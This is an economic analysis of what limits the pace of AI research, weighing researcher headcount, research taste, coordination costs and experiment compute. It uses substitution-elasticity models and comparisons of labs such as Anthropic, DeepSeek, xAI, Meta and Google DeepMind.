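SlowCorp's employees are fewer, slower and less able than NormalCorp's. Greenblatt and Lifland assume a parallelisation penalty, so having five times as many people multiplies labour by only 5^0.7, or about 3.1. Speed has no such penalty, so thinking 50 times as fast multiplies labour by 50. For AutomatedCorp they assume a harsher penalty, so having 50 times the staff multiplies labour by only 50^0.3, or about 3.2. In both comparisons, most of the difference in labour comes from speed, which a laboratory can't get by hiring more people.

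Someone could therefore accept the thought experiment and still expect hiring to speed up progress only a little. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, doubling the staff would raise the pace of progress by 31 percent under the milder penalty and by 12 percent under the harsher one.

The thought experiment also adds little independent support for that weight. AutomatedCorp has about 160 times NormalCorp's labour, ignoring differences in quality. If this makes it 20 times as fast, labour has a weight of 0.59. That is close to the estimate Greenblatt gives elsewhere, but both figures come from much the same intuition.

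The quality of researchers could limit progress even if their number does not. Davidson notes that economists' estimates of bottlenecks measure the effect of firms adding workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. He expects limited compute to reduce the gains from better workers less than the gains from more workers. A laboratory could have thousands of engineers and still be short of twenty people who know which experiments to run. Hiring a thousand more engineers wouldn't solve that problem, and might worsen it if testing their weaker ideas took up chips.

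In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined AI systems that made the coding in research about 100 times as fast while humans still chose the experiments. They guessed that algorithms would then improve only about five times as fast, because the laboratory would still have to wait for runs and decide what to do next. They expected a 25-fold speed-up if AI could also match the best human researchers at every part of the job while working much faster. These forecasts are for systems far more capable than those of 2026. That year, Greenblatt privately estimated that AI had made research labour 1.7 times as productive, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

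In December 2025, the AI Futures Project revised its model and forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than it had before, largely because it now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less.

### How the AI Futures Project models taste

The revised model treats research taste, which here includes skill in setting research directions, as separate from coding. In simplified form, the model says:

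research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a laboratory completes experiments, and it depends on both coding labour and experiment compute. The model treats these two as mild complements, so faster coding helps less and less when the supply of chips is fixed. By contrast, a laboratory that doubles its taste gets twice as much research effort from the same throughput, however few chips it has. Better taste can therefore make up for a shortage of compute, up to the limit the model sets on how good taste can become.

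This result comes from the way the modellers wrote the formula. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a more concrete rule from an earlier, unfinished version, in which a research team with a taste of 4 draws four experiments at random and runs the one with the largest expected gain for the time it takes. Under this rule, each addition to taste may help much less than the last. If the experiments' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best of two is worth 67 on average, the best of four 80 and the best of eight 89. But if exceptional experiments are common enough, as in the power law considered earlier, every doubling of taste raises the value of the chosen experiment by a third or more. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

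The revised model also assumes that the median researcher has a taste of 1 and that someone better than 99.9 percent of researchers has a taste of 3.7. Between those two points, taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each additional standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. The laboratory's taste is the average of its researchers' taste.

With these figures, the average researcher is only about 1.09 times as productive as the median one. A laboratory with the usual mixture of talent would therefore be just 9 percent more productive than one staffed entirely by median researchers. In a group of 1,000, the single best researcher would contribute about a third of one percent of the total output. The few researchers of that quality in a normal laboratory add little to its output, though a laboratory staffed entirely by them would be more than three times as productive.

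A plain average is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few people with exceptional taste determine a laboratory's progress. It probably gives the best researchers too little weight, because they often decide what everyone else works on. The modellers intended to replace it but didn't do so in time.

### What anyone knows about the spread of taste

The evidence consists mainly of researchers' guesses. In the survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers estimated that a laboratory staffed entirely by the best researchers would progress six times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. On one reading of the survey, replacing a real laboratory's mixed staff with top researchers would make it only about 2.5 times as fast. The real staff would then be roughly 2.5 times as productive as an all-median staff, compared with only 1.09 times in the revised model. If the survey is closer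 to the truth, the best people already in a laboratory account for much of its progress, and losing them would do serious damage.

A survey with 12 responses gives some support to the assumption that each step up the range multiplies research taste by the same factor. The estimated gain per step was about the same near the top of the range as from the middle upwards. The modellers acknowledge that so few responses are weak evidence.

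Direct measurements of research taste would be better, but *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* points out that researchers have studied taste less than engineering. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* finds no good way to measure a researcher's quality. RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, contains small, isolated problems, while a laboratory's projects can involve millions of lines of code.

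Even very high pay offers don't measure the value of research taste alone. Epoch AI points out that many top researchers also manage teams and know trade secrets, including the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A company that hires such researchers gets some of the benefit of another laboratory's compute. Their judgement may seem superior partly because they know which experiments have already failed.

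Taste may also depend on compute more generally. *You can't skip exploration* divides research production into how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each and how well they choose what to explore. But researchers learn to choose partly by running experiments, and lessons from old models can become outdated when new ones behave differently. A laboratory with few chips would then struggle both to develop taste and to use it. This seriously complicates the idea that taste can substitute for compute, although people can also learn from colleagues and published results.

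METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts rapid progress without relying on AI developing superhuman research taste. Its assumptions are deliberately conservative, yet most of its simulations show research output rising 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. But it assumes that compute keeps growing at current rates, so it can't show how much a laboratory could achieve with better researchers and the same chips.

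Staff changes could help show whether the number of researchers or their taste matters more. A laboratory that loses five leading researchers and hires fifty competent ones should speed up if numbers matter more. If taste matters more, it should slow down, and its remaining researchers should use more of their compute on experiments that produce nothing useful.

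## What adding staff to large laboratories has done

A laboratory might hire fifty researchers with good judgement, have enough chips for all of them, and still gain very little. New employees need training, have to find out what everyone else is doing, and wait for experiments to finish just as their colleagues do. Some people think coordination and waiting, rather than a shortage of people or chips, set the pace of AI research.

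### Brooks's law

The best-known version of this argument comes from ordinary software. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced programmers have to interrupt their work to train newcomers. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

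Suppose ten engineers are preparing a training run and their manager adds five more. For the first four weeks the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time, so the team does 30 person-weeks of work instead of 40. After that, all fifteen are fully productive. If the job had 40 person-weeks of work left when the newcomers joined, the larger team would finish in about 4.7 weeks instead of four. If it had 100 left, the larger team would finish in about 8.7 weeks instead of ten.

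Brooks's law is therefore mainly a warning about hiring shortly before a deadline. A laboratory that plans its research years ahead should make up the time spent training new staff, unless it grows so fast that much of its staff is always new. Anthropic may be in that position. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates the company's median employee has been there for roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Fast hiring alone could explain this. If a company grows 2.7-fold a year, as Anthropic recently did, and nobody leaves, half of its employees will have been there for less than eight and a half months.

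### An exponent for duplicated effort

Economists usually express the parallelisation penalty as a single number, written as the Greek letter lambda:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^lambda

If lambda is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. Under this rule, adding staff always helps, whereas Brooks thought it could do harm. Lambda therefore describes the long run better than the weeks before a deadline.

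| Lambda | Pace with twice the staff | Pace with ten times the staff | Staff needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 5.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times |

These figures leave out any shortage of chips, which would reduce the gains further.

The values of lambda that people use for AI research are mostly assumptions, including the 0.7 and 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland chose for their imaginary companies. Whitfill and Wu include lambda in their model of four laboratories but didn't have to estimate it. They apply it to people and chips together, so it drops out of the ratio they study, which is chips to staff. In their model, doubling both a laboratory's chips and its staff yields less than twice the progress.

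It is difficult to estimate lambda from history because ideas also get harder to find. Suppose a field doubles its researchers over ten years and its pace rises by only 41 percent. The researchers may have duplicated each other's work, in which case lambda is 0.5, or they may have worked together perfectly on problems that had become harder. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes an experiment to tell these explanations apart in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Larger and larger groups of AI agents would work for the same length of time on the same research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. Researchers could then see how many agents it takes before additional ones mostly repeat the others' work.

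### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell also thinks the usual formula is wrong for very large groups. As long as lambda is above zero, the formula allows any pace of progress if the group is large enough. He gives the example of a factory trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably do this several times.

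He therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which is whatever lets people divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once instead of taking turns on the production line. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents, do something similar for AI research. In Trammell's model, useful research effort equals the effort available or the amount this technology can handle, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory can usefully coordinate 600 researchers, hiring the 601st adds nothing until its coordination methods improve.

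Some of the delay in AI research comes from computation. A training run updates a model many times, and each update starts from the result of the previous one, so adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point. More chips also let a laboratory run more experiments side by side. A final run like GPT-4.5's takes months, and extra researchers can do little to speed it up once it has started.

Suppose a new model takes six months of research and then a four-month training run. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total from ten months to seven, so models would arrive about 1.4 times as fast. Even if research took no time, training would still take four months. But if researchers start on the next model during the run, a long run delays each model without making releases less frequent by the same proportion. The wait slows progress more when researchers need the result to decide what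 to try next.

Trammell thinks that a lack of research effort has so far usually mattered more than problems of this kind, because methods of coordination improved quickly enough. He is concerned about what happens after AI automates research and the number of researchers explodes. If parallelisation technology improves as fast as research effort grows, it causes no delay. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, progress keeps accelerating, though less sharply. If it improves more slowly still, progress may speed up but then stop accelerating.

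AI systems that do research could be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records without months of training. But copies also tend to share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Anthropic already shows signs of a coordination problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study the company published, describes human attention as the bottleneck for its AI agents' output. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. They also spend about 20 percent more time in meetings, and Claude waits for a person during about 80 percent of an interactive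 session, according to *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026).

This is evidence of waiting, but it doesn't clearly favour coordination over labour as the explanation. If agents are idle because nobody has time to direct them, Anthropic is short of human labour, and hiring people who can direct agents should help. Meetings may also have become longer because the company tripled in size.

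### How fast Anthropic has grown

The best public record of a laboratory's growth comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the American securities regulator on October 26 in preparation for selling shares and amended a week later. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, a 5.6-fold increase in 21 months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that staff grew by about 170 percent in the last twelve of those months, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

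Other counts are less reliable. The news site The Information gave figures in its organisation charts (Pasricha, 2025, *Anthropic*; Palazzolo, 2026, *Anthropic*). Revelio Labs, a data company, published its own quarterly estimates in *How many employees does Anthropic have?*

| Date | Filing or press report | Revelio Labs' estimate for that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | roughly 300 (press) | 729 |
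| December 2024 | about 940 (filing) | 1,341 |
| September 2025 | about 1,960 (calculated from the filing) | 2,467 |
| November 2025 | more than 2,000 (press) | 3,134 |
| May 2026 | around 3,000 (press) | 4,747 |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 (filing) | not given |

Revelio Labs' estimate of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2024 is 43 percent higher than Anthropic's own figure. The press count for May 2026 is probably too low, because steady growth between the two September figures would have given Anthropic about 3,700 employees by then. Anyone who compares laboratories using such outside estimates can easily mistake a counting error for a difference between companies.

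Total headcount also overstates the growth in research staff. Technical employees fell from 61 to 56 percent of Anthropic's staff in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. If both growth figures cover roughly the same twelve months, technical staff rose from about 1,200 to about 3,000, or 2.5-fold. Many of these people build products rather than do research. Research accounts for only 12 percent of Anthropic's advertised jobs and 7 percent of OpenAI's, while sales and related work accounts for 31 and 28 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic*.

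These changes matter for studies that use total headcount. Whitfill and Wu had only total figures and assumed that the share of research staff stayed constant. If that share was already falling by 2024, when their data end, they overestimated how fast research labour was growing.

With lambda between 0.3 and 0.7 and Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, a 2.5-fold increase in researchers would raise the pace of progress by 16 to 42 percent. Anthropic's computing bill grew faster, and in the first nine months of 2026 it was about 4.3 times what it had been in the same months of 2025. If compute for experiments grew at the same rate, it would have raised the pace by about 93 percent under the same weights. But the bill includes chips that serve customers, and revenue grew far more than either staff or computing costs, so compute for experiments may have grown much less.

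### Counting the authors of model papers

The author lists on laboratories' papers about their models offer a rough check on headcount. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 credits about 200, which is plausible for a company that reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers at the time.

But laboratories credit people by different rules. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model on which it built R1, lists people who labelled data and handled business and legal compliance as well as engineers. It also lists some people who had already left. A long list may include people who spent a few days on one component, and it omits researchers whose ideas didn't make it into the model. Anthropic credits its model reports to the company, so they give no count of contributors. A list fifteen times as long is good evidence that more people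 took part, but not that a laboratory had fifteen times the research labour.

### Steady progress from growing inputs

Since 2024, the best available models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, depending on the releases compared. Laboratories have been hiring staff and buying chips throughout. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, which would be about fivefold a year.

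The pace barely changed despite all this growth, but it might have fallen without more staff and chips, because ideas get harder to find. The steady pace doesn't show which input prevented a fall, because staff and compute grew together. If only researchers mattered, and both inputs grew as fast everywhere as Ho and Whitfill found at OpenAI, gaining another 15 points must have taken about 2.3 times as much research labour each year as the year before. If only chips mattered, it must have taken 3.7 times as much compute. With Greenblatt's weights, it must have taken about 2.9 times as much of the two combined. All three accounts fit the same steady pace, and nobody has an independent measure of how quickly the work is getting harder.

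Coordination and waiting could also explain why progress stayed at 15 points. If progress depends on how many rounds of experiments a laboratory can run one after another in a year, adding more people and chips might not increase it.

We could learn more from a change in pace, but only if the inputs to research didn't all change together. METR reported that Anthropic's models have gained points faster since October 2025, but by September 2026 the company also had far more staff, chips and AI agents than a year before.

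Comparing companies is also difficult because many engineers move between them, which adds staff to one laboratory and takes them from another without adding any to the industry. According to a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, described in Fortune (2025), engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These recruits already knew how Anthropic's competitors worked, so each was probably more useful than an ordinary recruit.

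Progress also leads to hiring. Second Thoughts argues that early success at OpenAI and Anthropic attracted money, customers and talented staff, which helped them stay ahead. A successful laboratory will therefore end up with many researchers and many chips, even if only one of the two caused its success.

### Six laboratories compared

Laboratories that had unusual combinations of staff, chips and results are easier to learn from. In the table below, DeepSeek's reported staff comes from *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a January 2025 analysis, and its reported chips from The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. Anthropic's spending comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The judgements of 2026 results come from Second Thoughts, a commentator's newsletter, and date from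 the second quarter of that year.

| Laboratory | Staff | Compute | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Grew about 2.3-fold a year, 2022 to 2025 | Spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, 2022 to 2025 | Led for three years after ChatGPT; roughly level with Anthropic in spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | About 940 at the end of 2024; 5,300 in September 2026 | $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025; $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | Ahead of OpenAI in late 2025, according to most insiders |
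| Google DeepMind | More than 3,000 people credited on Gemini 2.5 in 2025 | Google has almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined | Behind both in spring 2026 |
| Meta | Cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025 | One of five companies able to spend billions on a model | No leading general-purpose model by spring 2026 |
| xAI | Small research staff; important people leaving in 2026 | Two of the largest data centres | Well behind in spring 2026 |
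| DeepSeek | Reportedly 100 to 150 engineers in January 2025 | Reportedly about 50,000 Nvidia chips in January 2025 | Close to American models 7 to 10 months older |

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the most striking case of a small team getting good results. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that was somewhat weaker than OpenAI's reasoning model o1 but better for many tasks than any other company's model. OpenAI had worked on the methods behind o1 for years. DeepSeek probably began in earnest only after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, which would have left it at most four months.

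This suggests that a laboratory doesn't need thousands of people to get close to the best models. It is much weaker evidence about what it takes to lead, because OpenAI had already shown that training a model to reason in this way was worth the effort. The same applies to V3, which caught up with a kind of model OpenAI had released almost two years earlier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considered V3 the more important technical achievement and said R1 mostly built on known methods. He competes with DeepSeek and wants America to restrict its access to chips, so he had reasons to emphasise how far behind DeepSeek was.

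DeepSeek may also have had more compute per researcher than its American competitors in early 2025. With 50,000 chips and 100 to 150 engineers, it would have had between 330 and 500 chips per engineer. Amodei estimated that the major American companies had two or three times as many chips. A company with that many chips and Anthropic's 940 employees would have had between 106 and 160 per employee, or about 175 to 260 counting only technical staff, who made up 61 percent of the total. These numbers are rough, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many of its chips were available for research, but they don't support the popular view that its team made up for a severe lack of chips through brilliance.

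This doesn't contradict what DeepSeek's founder told investors in 2026, when he blamed the company's weaker models on a lack of chips. By then, American companies had reportedly moved much further ahead in compute.

### xAI

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and later merged into SpaceX, approached the problem from the opposite direction. It built two giant data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, in record time, with a much smaller research staff than Google's or OpenAI's. In spring 2026 Second Thoughts considered it an unimportant competitor. Important employees kept leaving, and xAI was handing Colossus 1 over to Anthropic because it couldn't make use of it.

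A laboratory that gives up a whole data centre is unlikely to be held back mainly by a lack of chips. This is some evidence against the idea that compute alone decides who leads, and fits the view that xAI was short of good researchers. But laboratories also need chips to serve customers, and xAI may have had capacity left over because too few people wanted its models. It also started about eight years after OpenAI and lost experienced people. If they left because of how Musk managed the company, hiring more researchers might not have solved the problem.

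### Meta

Meta had money and chips and had employed well-known AI researchers for a decade, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. That summer it recruited researchers from other laboratories for a small new group under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI. In October it cut about 600 jobs elsewhere in its AI division. Wang told employees that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would have more responsibility.

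Wang's explanation for the job cuts is close to Brooks's own argument. Meta acted on it even though it could easily have paid the 600 people, so it was evidently not trying to maximise headcount. But managers who cut jobs usually say that the organisation will become faster, so the explanation is weak evidence that size had been the problem. Second Thoughts blames dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership for Meta's results.

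Meta's later models cannot settle the matter either, because the company changed its leaders, researchers and methods at the same time as the size of its teams. Better models could result from the expensive recruits rather than from smaller teams, and poor ones could result from the disruption. Second Thoughts also gave its verdict only about half a year after the job cuts, when the new group had had little time to produce results.

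### Google's merger

Google's reorganisation in April 2023 comes closer to a test of coordination. Until then, the company had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which worked on language models separately and divided the company's researchers and chips between them. Merging them into Google DeepMind added no staff or chips, but allowed Google to use those it had on one project. It announced the first Gemini model in December 2023.

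If the merger sped Google up, some of what had slowed the two laboratories was effort wasted by working apart, rather than a shortage of computing power or staff. That seems plausible, because two teams that build similar models repeat many of the same experiments, and neither has enough computing power for a training run as large as they could do together. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had already frightened Google into treating language models as urgent, so the company would probably have moved staff and chips to them even without a merger. Nobody can tell how good a model either laboratory would have built alone with that extra support.

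The merger didn't put Google permanently ahead, even though the company had more chips than almost any competitor and thousands of people had contributed to its models. Second Thoughts cites an informal 2026 survey of programmers' preferred AI tools in which fewer than one percent chose Gemini. Several engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them stop using Anthropic's Claude.

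The example is evidence against the simple view that the laboratory with the most chips or the most researchers wins. It doesn't show that Google's research was slow, because preferences between coding tools also depend on the software around the model and on what a company chooses to build. Google's chips also have to run Search, YouTube and a cloud business, so its total supply is a poor guide to how many chips each researcher could use for experiments.

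## How far researchers can stand in for compute

Comparing laboratories reveals little about what any one of them would gain from more researchers without more chips. Economists usually approach such questions by measuring how easily one input replaces another. The few who have tried this for AI research disagree about whether people and chips are complements or substitutes, and one study reached both answers from the same data.

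### The constant-elasticity formula

The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. A more general formula allows other values:

Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. Each is measured as a multiple of today's level, so all three now equal 1. The weight a applies to compute here, whereas it applied to labour in the earlier formula. If a is 0.3, one percent more compute would raise the pace by 0.3 percent from today's levels, and one percent more labour would raise it by 0.7 percent.

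The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If r is 1, the two inputs add up, and a laboratory could do research with only one of them. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of 1. If r is negative, the inputs are complements. If r is far below zero, they work like left and right shoes, and output depends only on the scarcer one.

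### The ceiling

Suppose a laboratory keeps its chips at K = 1 and adds more and more labour. If r is −0.4, L^r equals 1 divided by L^0.4, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. The sum inside the brackets therefore approaches a, and the pace approaches a^(1/r), a limit that no amount of labour can exceed unless the laboratory also gets more chips. With a at 0.5, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, when r is −0.4, and 0.5^(−5), or 32, when r is −0.2.

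The table shows how the pace rises on the way there, with a at 0.5 and the chips unchanged.

| r | Elasticity | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | 331 | no limit |

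Doubling research labour raises the pace of research by between 33 and 47 percent in every row, so a laboratory deciding whether to double its research staff hardly needs to know the elasticity. The elasticity matters far more when forecasting the effect of a thousand times as much AI labour, because the pace then rises by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 331. It is hard to measure because all the rows predict much the same progress as long as the mix of people and chips changes only modestly.

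Tom Davidson's figures in Forethought's essay on bottlenecks follow from the same formula. He rounds the two ceilings to 6 and 30, and adds ceilings of 102 for r = −0.15 and 1,024 for r = −0.1. He had heard that economists' estimates of r for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling for AI research between about 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

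Davidson starts from a guess about the ceiling and works back to r. He bases the guess on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of what abundant labour could do. Someone who finds a ceiling of six plausible has no reason to accept his range for r, and Davidson grants that a sceptic could defend this position.

Forethought's interviews with five researchers don't narrow the range much. The researchers estimated that 900 times the labour would give speed-ups of 2 to 20 times. With a at 0.5, those estimates correspond to values of r between about −1 and −0.07, which cover most of the range that Davidson attributes to economists.

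In the table, with a thousand times the labour, the pace is 10 times today's if r is −0.2 and 32 times if r is 0. This seems to conflict with Davidson's claim that the choice between these two values makes little difference until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

The weight a also matters, although Davidson treats it as less important. The Gemini researcher's guess implies a weight of 0.7 for compute, which lowers the two ceilings from 5.7 and 32 to 2.4 and 6. A small error about which input is scarcer today can therefore change the forecast as much as a large error about the elasticity.

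The ceiling limits the speed of research, so a laboratory that reached it would still make discoveries. Erdil and Barnett made the stronger claim, in a piece for Epoch AI, that an elasticity of 0.7 would stop a runaway improvement in software before efficiency had risen even tenfold. Davidson could not work out how they got the tenfold figure. Progress would slow if ideas became harder to find, but the timing depends on how quickly that happens, which the formula leaves out.

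With unlimited labour, the ceiling would disappear. Davidson mentions that an endless supply of AI workers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so run experiments without chips. Nobody proposes this as a research method, but it shows that the formula can't be exactly right for every amount of labour.

### Evidence from factories

The figure of 0.7 comes from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014). The published version (2021) lowered it to between 0.5 and 0.7. If AI research worked like American manufacturing, and chips and labour had equal weight today, unlimited labour would make the research only two to five times as fast.

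Oberfield and Raval compared factories in high-wage and low-wage areas. If factories in high-wage areas use far more machinery per worker, machines must replace workers easily. But wages may also be high somewhere because the local factories use unusual technology. To deal with this, they used differences in climate, among other things. Pleasant weather attracts workers and so affects wages, but it shouldn't affect how a factory makes its products.

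In a study of manufacturing, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and machines was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within single plants. The figure for manufacturing as a whole is higher because, when wages rise, goods from plants that use a lot of labour become more expensive and customers buy more from plants that rely on machines. This shift in purchases accounts for about a third of the total substitution.

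It isn't clear which of the two figures fits a laboratory. A single research project may resemble a factory, with a fairly fixed need for chips and people. But a laboratory can switch from projects that need many chips to ones that need few, much as customers switch between factories. The lower figure would imply that unlimited labour could at most double the pace of AI research, and might raise it by only a third. Even people who think compute limits progress rarely claim that the limit is so tight.

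One of Davidson's reasons for distrusting the comparison is that bottlenecks tend to weaken once firms have had time to reorganise. When Oberfield and Raval allow for changes in the available technology, the elasticity falls between their main estimate and 1. This would favour Davidson's range over 0.7, but it gives no reason to expect a value above 1.

Economists don't agree on the figure even for ordinary industries. Oberfield and Raval list estimates of 0.78 and 0.80 for manufacturing, and, for whole economies, 1.25 from a comparison of countries and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty's work. The last two would make labour and capital substitutes, and they fall outside the range Davidson had heard about. Estimates from the rest of the economy can therefore support opposite conclusions about AI, depending on which one is used.

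### Evidence from computer vision

Research on AI itself would be a better guide. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) analysed 136 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, of which 96 classified images and 40 located objects in images.

For each model, they compared its improvement over the results that other papers at the time used as a baseline, the compute it took to train, and the quality of the research team, which is the hardest of the three to measure. To estimate team quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference from facts about the authors, such as their earlier publications. The network had to reduce its information about each team to a single number, which they used as the team's human capital.

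Across both tasks, a one percent increase in compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and a one percent increase in human capital was associated with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. A laboratory that divided its budget in the same proportion would spend a little over a third of it on compute. Separate estimates of this share for the two tasks range from 29 to 44 percent. In most other American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20 percent of research spending.

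By these figures, compute contributes much more to research progress than ordinary laboratory equipment does, but less than people do. The figures also imply strongly diminishing returns, since doubling both inputs would speed up progress by only 34 to 39 percent.

Besiroglu and colleagues then tested this first calculation's assumption that the elasticity is 1. If people and compute were complements, projects with a strong team and little compute, or a weak team and a lot of compute, should have done worse than the Cobb-Douglas formula predicts. They found hardly any sign of this. Their estimates of the elasticity cluster tightly around 1, and are slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

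The result is the best published evidence that the simple formula is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't isolate how experiments contribute to better methods, which is what matters here. The study counts only the compute that trained the published model, not the failed experiments that came before. A larger training run also improves accuracy directly, even when the method is no better, so the weight of compute reflects total progress, including the gains from training larger models.

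The three economists point out that human capital has no natural unit either. If the neural network had measured larger gaps between strong and weak teams, the same data would have given people a smaller weight. The finding that people count for nearly twice as much as compute is therefore less certain than the reported decimals make it look. The method for testing the elasticity is also an approximation that works well only near 1, so it is poorly suited to ruling out values far from 1.

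### Four laboratories from 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute from spending by frontier AI companies. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method assumes that each laboratory gets its research done as cheaply as it can. Such a laboratory shifts money between chips and staff until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of progress. If chips then become cheaper, the last dollar spent on chips adds more, so the laboratory buys more chips for each researcher until the two are level again. How many more it buys depends on how well chips can replace researchers:

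log(compute per researcher) = constant + elasticity × log(wage / price of compute)

The following figures show the response when the price of compute halves and wages stay the same.

| Elasticity | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute relative to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |

If laboratories spend a growing share of their money on compute while compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute must be above 1. At the four laboratories, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose even faster than the relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes and remove the limit that a fixed supply of compute would put on research progress.

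Their second estimate assumes that researchers need near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the largest models. The relevant price is then that of one such experiment, which equals the price of compute multiplied by the amount of compute in a frontier training run. This price has risen relative to wages because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. Laboratories nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, so the same behaviour now suggests that researchers and compute are complements, with an estimate of −0.10.

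The same facts can give very different elasticities of substitution between researchers and compute, depending on whether compute is counted in raw units or in near-frontier experiments. In a hypothetical laboratory, the price of compute halves over some years while wages stay the same, and both the largest training run and research compute per researcher grow tenfold. Counted in raw units, compute per researcher grows tenfold as its price halves, so the elasticity is log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3. Counted in near-frontier experiments, which each need ten times as much compute as before, the price rises fivefold and the number per researcher stays the same, so the elasticity is 0.

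If research compute per researcher had grown twelvefold, the laboratory would be running 20 percent more near-frontier experiments per researcher, even though each costs five times as much. That gives an elasticity of −0.11. A laboratory that minimizes its costs can't behave this way, because it would be buying more of the input that had become more expensive. Theory therefore rules out negative values, and a negative estimate means that either the data or the assumptions are wrong. Whitfill and Wu treat theirs as statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that more labour adds nothing without more near-frontier experiments, which is the strict ceiling claim.

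### Reasons to distrust both estimates

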